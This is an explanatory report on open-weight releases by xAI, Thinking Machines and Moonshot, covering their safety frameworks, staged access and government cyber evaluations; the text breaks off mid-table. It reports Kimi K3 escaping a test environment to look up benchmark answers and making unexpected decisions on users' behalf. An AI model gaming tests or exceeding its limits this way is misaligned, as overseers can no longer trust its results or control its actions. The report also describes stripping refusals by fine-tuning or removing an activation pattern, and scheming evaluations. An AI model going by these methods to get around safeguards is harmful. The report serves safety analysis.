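xAI released Grok-1 as a base model with 314 billion parameters, taken from a stage of training in October 2023. The Verge Today reported that xAI had not fine-tuned it for dialogue or any other application. xAI had not trained the model to refuse requests, so users had no refusals to remove. xAI's *grok-1* page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

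The second release came with more conditions. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as xAI's best of the previous year, but xAI lists it as Grok 2 on its download page. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that research and non-commercial use were free, but that the licence prohibited using the model to train other large AI models. This kind of restriction protects xAI's business but does not stop criminals from misusing the model. An engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* called some of the terms anti-competitive.

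xAI's *Grok 2* page explains how to download about 500 gigabytes of files and run them on eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. It says nothing about safety tests. It also shows how limited the interest in an old, large model can be, with about 7,800 downloads in a month, compared with more than three million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Musk's August 2025 pledge to open Grok 3 fell due in late February 2026. On 8 February he answered "Yes" when asked on X about opening the model. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated it. About a year after the original pledge, Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarised Reddit users' complaints that the model was still unavailable. Those complaints are weak evidence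 by themselves, but xAI's pages for its open models support them, offering Grok-1 and Grok 2 but not mentioning Grok 3. xAI does not appear to have published the weights by early December 2026, more than nine months after the deadline.

Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports that Musk has also promised to open xAI's current 0.5-trillion-parameter production model by the end of 2026, after a model three times larger replaces it. His earlier promise to open Grok 3 remains unmet, so xAI may open the newer model first.

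Missing the release date for Grok 3 matters because developers and researchers plan around statements like Musk's. It is not a safety failure, and keeping the model private may even have prevented some misuse. Musk tied the release only to the passage of time and did not name a test that Grok 3 had to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI is holding it back for safety, for business reasons or because nobody has got round to releasing it.

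### xAI's late safety framework

xAI's record on its safety framework is similar. As a signatory of the Seoul commitments, it had promised to publish one by the Paris summit in February 2025. What xAI (2025) published that month was a draft covering only future models "not currently in development", with a promise to update it within three months.

The draft listed suitable tests, including questions on practical virology and professional hacking challenges, but in place of most thresholds it gave "X%" and an example figure. The examples were strict enough that they could have restricted real releases if xAI had adopted them. xAI suggested 65% for one set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which GPT-4 had already scored 82.2%, and 15% for the virology test, on which the best models scored 35.4%.

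xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May for finishing its safety framework, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July the company released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published the finished framework on 20 August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul. Three days later it published the Grok 2.5 weights.

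In the finished version, xAI (2025) dropped the example thresholds for dangerous knowledge and skill. It set two others:

- The deployed system must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- The model must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called these thresholds nearly meaningless and complained that xAI had not said whether it met the first. The second is weak because a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The first looks stricter, but users can reword a question and try again. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions and each rewording has an independent chance of success, someone who tries 20 versions has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96^20). Real attempts are not fully independent,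 so the true figure could be lower, but a determined user can make far more than 20 attempts.

A more basic problem for open weights is that the first threshold applies to the deployed system. xAI's main safeguard for biology and chemistry is a set of AI filters that monitor conversations and block answers on particular topics. Without those filters, a downloaded model could far exceed a limit that it met on xAI's servers. The framework covers the "release" of models in general terms, but it sets no conditions for publishing weights and does not require testing a model after hostile fine-tuning.

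xAI also changed a passage about models with hacking skills. The February draft said that releasing a model with a high risk of misuse might still be beneficial overall if it helped defenders more than attackers. By August the same passage covered only release to "certain trusted parties". The new wording gives no support to publishing the weights of such a model, because a download cannot be limited to trusted parties for long.

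At the end of 2025, xAI (2025) reissued the document as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it said complied with California's new law. The latest version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, follows the EU Code of Practice closely. It requires a finding of acceptable risk before any public release, and safeguards that take account of how xAI distributes the model. These rules are better for open weights than the company's earlier ones, but this version no longer gives numbers for either of the 2025 thresholds and leaves xAI to judge overall what is "acceptable". If xAI does release Grok 3 or the 0.5-trillion-parameter model, it will be useful to check whether a written assessment treats the download separately from the hosted service.

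### Is holding back the best model a safety measure?

The commercial reasons are better documented. The Decoder attributes Alibaba's closed models in spring 2026 to the company's search for revenue, and the custom licences on Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 2 restrict what users can do with them. Alibaba's reversals are also hard to explain by risk alone. If Qwen3.8-Max was safe enough to publish in the summer, a safety case for closing Qwen4-Max in November would have to rest on some new ability. Alibaba has described limiting the newer model's attack skills, which if anything suggests that model is safer to release.

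Keeping Qwen4-Max closed for commercial reasons can still reduce risk, because anyone who wants to misuse it has to use a service where Alibaba can see the requests and close the account. How much this helps depends partly on which other models are available. Suppose a developer hosts a model that is very good at finding software flaws and plans to publish it after 12 months. If a competitor publishes an equally good model after five, defenders have had five months to prepare, and withholding the first model for another seven adds almost no protection. OpenAI faced the same limit when it delayed the full release of GPT-2.

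A five-month delay between hosting a model and releasing its weights could be valuable in cybersecurity. Software companies could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own code, then distribute the updates before attackers can run the model privately. Defenders would keep an advantage after the release if they had access to a newer, stronger hosted model. The benefit is smaller for hospitals, small firms and others that install updates late or cannot afford the best service. A few months help less in biology, where better screening of DNA orders or new vaccines can take years.

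Delaying the release of weights also lets a developer learn from its users, but only if it hosts the same model first. xAI ran Grok 2 as a product before publishing it, so it had a long record of how people tried to misuse that model. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for download and through its API at the same time, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Wan2.7 Tops Design Arena*, so it had no earlier period of monitored use. Experience with a larger related model is at best a partial substitute, because models of different sizes can have different weaknesses.

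Small size is unreliable protection too. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B clearly outperformed the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B on several visual tasks, well under a year after the larger model came out. Small models are also easier to misuse in one respect, because an attacker can run and retrain them without renting a data centre, where somebody might notice. Faisal describes Qwen4-35B-A3B as small enough to run on a home machine, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says that Alibaba designed it for local use. Grok 2 needs far more hardware, and it was well behind the best models by the time xAI published it.

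Publishing only models that are smaller or older than the developer's best also sets no limit over the long term on how capable the published models can be, because they improve along with the best one. The practice gave acceptable results while even the strongest models offered attackers little help. Once a developer's best model is far above a danger threshold, the model one step behind may be above it too. Only testing that particular model with its safeguards removed can show whether it is.

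## Thinking Machines' Inkling: access widened in stages

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, ran a test of this kind on its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing them in July 2026. On 31 July, the day after the second release, the company published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It proposes that developers of stronger models widen access in steps, and only as they gather evidence about a model's dangers and about how well others can defend against misuse. The company had released both Inkling models without most of these steps, and first applied the approach to a successor, Inkling 2 Small, in November.

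### Two conditions for opening a model

Thinking Machines argues that people should be able to shape the AI they work with, and that without strong open models a few labs would hold most of the expertise. But it considers publishing models indiscriminately unsafe. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working exploits without human guidance. If anyone could download such a model, it could help defenders fix flaws but also help attackers exploit the many unpatched systems. Thinking Machines does not claim to know which side would gain more.

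Under the proposal's first condition, the developer tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it for them, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. The second condition concerns what the company calls the ecosystem, meaning everyone who would have to deal with misuse. Software owners need to patch their systems and learn to detect attacks in progress, and researchers need to build defensive tools.

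Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks mostly assess what a model can do. Under the second condition, a developer could refuse to publish a model in March and reasonably publish the same file in September because defenders had caught up. But defenders prepare best by working with the capable model, and anyone with access could misuse it. Thinking Machines would therefore give access to people it has vetted first, then widen it quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

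### What each stage is for

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access for defenders | Which flaws the model can find and how attackers might use it | Choice of users, filters, logs and shutdown |
| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | How well people can turn the model into a defensive tool, and what retraining does to it | The weights, logs, guardrails and the right to end access |
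| Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers | How its safeguards fail and how dangerous it can become | Choice of researchers, and the weights if the work stays on its servers |
| Monitored public access | How a much larger group tries to misuse it | Filters, logs, account bans and shutdown |
| Open weights | What people do with no restrictions, as far as they report it | Nothing over downloaded copies |

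The first stage resembles telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can issue a fix before the public finds out. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so it never had to decide how much time defenders needed before the public could safely download them.

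Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a platform called Tinker, where customers can also choose how training scores the model's answers. As an example of the benefit, the company cites the winners of a US government contest, the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. It acknowledges that fine-tuning also lets people do more harm than prompting alone.

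Safety researchers sometimes need to study a model's internals. Using open weights, they found that refusals often depend on a single pattern in a model's internal activity, which an attacker can remove, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The proposal would let vetted researchers do such work "under controlled conditions" before publication, but doesn't specify whether they would receive the weights. If they did, the company would have to trust the researchers not to leak them, as Meta did before the first LLaMA leaked.

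Monitored public access produces the most data about ordinary misuse. It provides less information about the most dangerous users, who have good reason to wait for the download if they know one is coming. A developer that sees no serious attacks during this stage therefore learns only a little about what will happen once monitoring ends.

These stages need not end in publication. At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It did not specify what evidence would justify the next step, how to treat uncertainty, which changes should halt progress or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promised a more detailed framework that would answer these questions.

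### How the company tested Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion at a time, and accepts text, images and sound. Thinking Machines tested it and the smaller Inkling-Small with three sets of internal evaluations:

- One covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking. It tested what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings.
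- Another covered general misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models used software tools.
- The last paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

The company also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for ways to make Inkling break the company's rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

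Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. This follows OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which included a second step of extra training in biology and hacking. Thinking Machines does not report that step, so its test represents a less capable attacker.

The company found Inkling comparable to existing open-weight models in all three parts of the assessment. It concluded that publication was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what those models already posed. This judgement about marginal risk is plausible given Inkling's general abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 63.8% for Inkling and 82.7% for the open-weight GLM 5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Thinking Machines said at launch that Inkling was not the strongest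 model available, open or closed.

The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to access. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even in compressed form. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and can run on a single high-end processor, yet it matches or beats the larger model on many tests. Thinking Machines decided that the smaller model did not meaningfully widen access, because people could already download models that were at least as capable in the dangerous fields.

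It treated the readiness of defenders similarly, noting that they already faced models at least as capable as Inkling. Inkling therefore probably gave them no new problem, but this doesn't show that they were coping with the existing models. In its first use, the second condition added little to the marginal-risk argument.

### Which results have numbers

The model cards give safety scores only for refusal tests. One of these, FORTRESS, combines harmful requests about subjects such as weapons and violence with harmless requests that resemble them. A model scores highly on both sets by refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones.

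| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

At launch, Thinking Machines Lab said Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of the open models it compared on this test. Inkling led Nemotron 3 Ultra by 0.4 points. Two weeks later, the model card for Inkling-Small added MiniMax M2.7, which handled harmful requests better than either Inkling model but refused more harmless ones.

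Refusal scores are useful to a business that plans to run Inkling unmodified. They are much less useful for judging the risk of publishing the model, since Thinking Machines itself wrote that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The results for weapons, hacking and loss of control matter most for judging that risk, especially those from the versions without refusals. The company describes all of these results in words. It doesn't name the models it used as a baseline for the dangerous abilities or say how close the scores were, although OpenAI had published both for gpt-oss.

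The day after the launch, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Outside testers have not supplied the missing detail. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta up to October 2026, but not Inkling. FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published a report on Inkling either.

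Apollo's other entries show why a tester's own account is useful. Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and found little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo also declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who know only that Apollo tested Inkling cannot tell whether it had similar reservations.

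Results can also go out of date before a release. The Inkling-Small that Thinking Machines previewed on 15 July scored 52.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 75.6% on the harmful half of FORTRESS. The version it published on 30 July scored 64.7% and 71.6%, so it was better at computer work and somewhat worse at refusing. Readers would need to know which version the company or its testers used for each dangerous-capability test.

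European regulators may be able to obtain more detail, because Inkling may have used enough computing in training for the EU AI Act to presume that it poses systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, the small unit into which a model divides its data. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the Act's threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show whether Inkling crosses it.

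### Separating dangerous knowledge from general ability

Thinking Machines hopes that models can become more intelligent without becoming more dangerous. If they can't, developers will eventually have to stop publishing their best models or accept the risk. The company hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities depend on specialist knowledge that a model acquires from particular documents. In biology, much of this knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which conditions or materials worked, that a model cannot easily derive from general principles. If a developer left those documents out of the training data, the model might stay useful for nearly everything else.

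O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter, an AI classifier then decided which of these to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

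The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, after the researchers excluded questions that a model could guess without the knowledge. They did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after the main training.

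Other attempts at filtering have had weaker effects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic lowered a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. OpenAI halved the biology data for gpt-oss, with no visible effect. A filter probably has to remove nearly all the relevant text, because a model can learn a fact from the few documents that remain.

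O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. This matters more for a model such as Inkling, which can take in up to a million tokens at once and scored 77.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Someone would still have to find the right documents, but the model could help with that.

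Thinking Machines Lab also acknowledges that a capable model might use reasoning to reconstruct what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* cannot rule this out, because its models were far too small to reason well. Reasoning could help even if it did not recover the exact facts. For example, if a procedure has five steps with ten plausible settings each, and only one combination works, a user guessing blindly faces 100,000 combinations. If a model can narrow each step to two settings, only 32 remain. The best test would be to train two strong reasoning models that differ only in the filter and compare them on practical laboratory problems, but this would be very expensive.

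Hacking seems harder to separate from useful skills than biology does, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing programs. Moonshot tried a version of this approach in 2026 by reducing the cyber training data for its Kimi models.

Thinking Machines presents all this as research and doesn't claim to have made Inkling safe this way. The model card says the company's data processing may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", and its *Training Data Documentation* is similarly general. Neither makes clear whether the company removed hazardous biology from Inkling's training data.

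### Which stages the Inkling models went through

Inkling went straight from the four outside testers to the public, with no period in which the public could use it only under monitoring. On 15 July, Thinking Machines published the weights, opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker and made it available through five other hosting companies. At this first launch, the company promised to release Inkling-Small's weights once it had finished testing them. It did so 15 days after the preview, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced.

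This doesn't contradict the proposal, which came later and would let a developer skip stages if the evidence supported it. But the releases could not show how well the stages worked.

Inkling 2 Small was the first real trial of the July proposal, which Thinking Machines said it was following when it launched the model on Tinker with closed weights on 5 November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the weights would follow "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming". Customers could fine-tune the model at once but could not download their fine-tuned versions until the company released the original weights. Without that restriction, anyone could have obtained a working copy of the model by fine-tuning it very slightly and downloading the result.

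Customers with access were therefore using and retraining the model before the outside testers had finished. That is easier to defend for a hosted model than for a download, because the company could still withdraw the hosted model if the testers found something serious. It is harder to reconcile with the idea of giving vetted defenders access first. Thinking Machines had also let people try early versions on the coding service OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha, but it did this to see how well the model programmed.

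A new assessment was necessary. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. On a test of automating office work, the score rose from 5% to 46%. Once released, Inkling 2 Small would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Stronger Chinese models were already available, so Thinking Machines could still make a marginal-risk argument. 박's post for the Korean PyTorch community, *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), reported that a recent version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 32.6 on the same index, against 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small before rounding.

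The planned gap of about a week gave the company some time to notice common kinds of misuse and act on the testers' findings, but it helped defenders much less. If owners patched a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, 90% would still be vulnerable after one week, and it would take seven weeks for the figure to fall below half. A short gap may have been enough for a model that trailed existing open models, but it would do little for one with abilities close to Mythos Preview's.

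Thinking Machines also put pressure on itself to find the test results acceptable by announcing the week of publication before the tests were complete. It said it would publish only after finishing the tests, but it did not say what results would stop publication. On 7 November, 박 found no weights on Hugging Face, which was consistent with the schedule.

The detailed framework that Thinking Machines promised in July, with criteria for access and stop conditions, does not appear to have been in place by November, when the company still cited the July proposal as the approach it was following. It had given no date for the framework, so it had not missed a deadline. A useful stop condition could be simple. For example, the company could commit to withholding the weights if a version of the model that does not refuse requests beat every downloadable model by more than a stated margin on a named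 test of laboratory troubleshooting. If Thinking Machines published the scores, outsiders could check them against the rule.

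## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: announced dates and reduced hacking ability

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after it began hosting the model. Thinking Machines later planned a gap a few days shorter for Inkling 2 Small. British and American government testers measured K3's hacking ability during those eleven days and published their findings four days before the weights came out. In October, Moonshot launched a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before opening the weights.

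### K3 arrives on the last promised day

Moonshot released K3 to the public through its website, apps and API on 16 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026". Some reports, including Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), presented this deadline as a fixed release date. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, the day of the deadline, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

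Lv also wrote that K3 had a modified MIT licence, meaning a variant of a short, very permissive software licence. That was true of Kimi K2 in 2025. The file that Moonshot AI published with K3 is called the "Kimi K3 License" and adds commercial conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
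- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to a company's internal use. The licence requires users to obey the law but has no list of banned uses like the one Meta attached to Llama. Leaving out such a list probably makes little difference to the risk.

K3 is also hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors of the kind used in AI data centres. But most users don't need their own hardware. Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, on the day of the upload. When several companies host a model, a user banned by one can try another, and each company decides which filters to run.

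### What Moonshot disclosed at launch

Moonshot called K3 its most capable model but acknowledged that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It described a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip without human help and checked it in simulation. An early version of K3 had also done most of the team's work on speeding up low-level code for graphics processors. Outside rankings broadly supported the claims. Lv reported that K3 ranked fourth worldwide on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability and first on a website-building leaderboard.

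According to the footnotes to Moonshot's benchmark results, GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filter intervened in 10% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark. This complicates comparisons between open and closed models, because such filters can lower a hosted model's score on harmless work and make an unfiltered competitor look better than it would in a comparison of raw ability.

The launch post listed three limitations. K3's answers could become unstable if the surrounding software failed to pass back its earlier reasoning, and it was less pleasant to use than the two leading closed models. It could also make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions were unclear, which is a safety concern for a model that works unsupervised. Moonshot therefore advised developers to write explicit limits into their instructions. K3 was already available for anyone to download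 when, in August, it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The post did not describe any tests of whether K3 could help people build weapons or break into computers. Moonshot published a technical report at the same time as the weights, so outsiders could not use it to argue for a delay.

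### The joint government assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that evaluate AI models, published their findings on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program, then reading and writing memory that should be out of reach, and then taking control of what the program does next. The final step is arbitrary code execution, or running any code the attacker chooses, which can give the attacker control of the target.

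The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

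K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its 32% came entirely from partial progress. The strongest US models achieved it on 20 flaws on average. In the network test, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

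GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is a more useful comparison than the American models for deciding whether to publish K3's weights, because it had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June and people could already download it. K3 beat it on both tests, so publishing K3 would probably increase the hacking ability available to people whom no company was monitoring. Press coverage, such as Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), emphasised the American models' lead.

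K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The testers had turned off the US models' service-level guardrails to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The table therefore exaggerates how much less useful K3 is to a criminal than the US models.

### How certain the results are

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Their estimates for other models used more tasks and covered more kinds of hacking, so K3's estimate had a wider confidence interval, the range of values that fit the evidence.

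With 41 tasks, K3's ExploitBench score has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way. That is far too small to explain the 44-point gap between K3 and the US models, but K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 could be partly luck. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on the network test, which makes the lead more believable.

K3 may be capable of arbitrary code execution even though it scored zero on all 41 tasks. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20. One complete network attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. That success proves that K3 can complete such an attack, and an attacker can choose among many targets. At a 10% success rate, someone who attacked 50 equally weak networks would expect to succeed against five.

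Real networks could be harder to hack, however, than the simulated one, which had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had put there for the model to find. But a skilled attacker might get better hacking results from K3 than UK AISI and CAISI did, because they did not report retraining it for hacking, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

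### Whether the eleven days worked as a stage

The interval was long enough for outsiders to find something important. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model and published their results in a week, while Moonshot alone still controlled when the weights came out. Moonshot could have delayed the upload while the agencies ran the tests they had left out, or while software companies used the hosted model to look for flaws in their own code.

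Moonshot had set up the interval before the weights' release for a different purpose. It said in its launch post that it was working with hosting companies and open-source developers on technical details to make the rollout reliable. The post did not name any test that K3 had to pass or any result that would delay the weights, and Moonshot published them on the planned date, four days after the assessment.

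Without a rule for when to withhold a model, people could read the same assessment as a reason to publish or to wait. K3 would have qualified for release if Moonshot had promised to withhold any model that achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, but not if it had promised to withhold any model that could complete a simulated network attack unaided.

Four days would also have been too short to fix much. Users could have removed any added refusals, and reducing the model's hacking ability would have meant repeating part of the training. Moonshot did reduce that ability three months later in K3.1 Pro, but copies of K3 were already in circulation.

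### K3.1 Pro and the removed training data

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October (24 October in Beijing) and promised to release the weights by 4 November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that Moonshot released them in November but does not give the day.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

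This time Moonshot discussed misuse at launch. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's main training and its post-training. It removed both when training the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

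This account also helps to explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. K3 may have had too little post-training to develop the skill. In July, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* had suggested that the weakness supported an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Too little post-training would explain the weak scores whether or not the accusation is true.

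Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The article appeared a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Maier adds that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

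Reducing a model's hacking ability is probably a more durable safeguard than teaching it to refuse, but Moonshot's three-month rule is a weak release condition. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, and a developer that far behind will usually satisfy the rule without removing any ability. The limit also rises whenever a stronger closed model comes out, even if its developer restricts who can use it.

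Moonshot argues for publishing its models on the grounds that open weights help defenders too, especially those who maintain old software that nobody has checked for years. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes an example from that summer, when an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decrypt files the agent had left behind. But reducing a model's ability to exploit flaws, as Moonshot did, also makes it less useful to defenders who need to check whether a flaw is serious.

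### What Moonshot's own scores show

Moonshot measured the effect of removing the security data with an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Moonshot also ran the benchmark on a version of K3.1 Pro that it had trained without removing the data.

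| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |

By this measure, K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, the model it replaced, and solved well over twice as many tasks. Its hacking ability was reduced only in comparison with a version that Moonshot never released. Keeping the security data would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over K3, and removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

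Even this small reduction may be partly due to chance. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the benchmark had 21 tasks, the smallest number that could produce all four percentages. If that is right, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by only two tasks, which could easily happen between two equally capable models. The percentages would also fit a benchmark of 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the evidence for a reduction somewhat stronger.

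The reduction put K3.1 Pro's score below that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model from another Chinese company, which K3.1 Pro would have outscored with the security data. Moonshot could therefore argue that K3.1 Pro added little risk beyond that of models already available, although the two models would be only one task apart on a 21-task benchmark.

The test is also easier than ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks all required arbitrary code execution, and K3 solved a third of them, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The hint and the extra attempts may explain some of this difference, and the flaws in V8 may be harder to exploit. A score of 81% on Moonshot's benchmark therefore doesn't mean K3.1 Pro can exploit four out of five flaws in well-protected software.

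### The UK test in December

UK AISI published its own results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out. It compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives details of each.

| Network | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
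|---|---|---|---|
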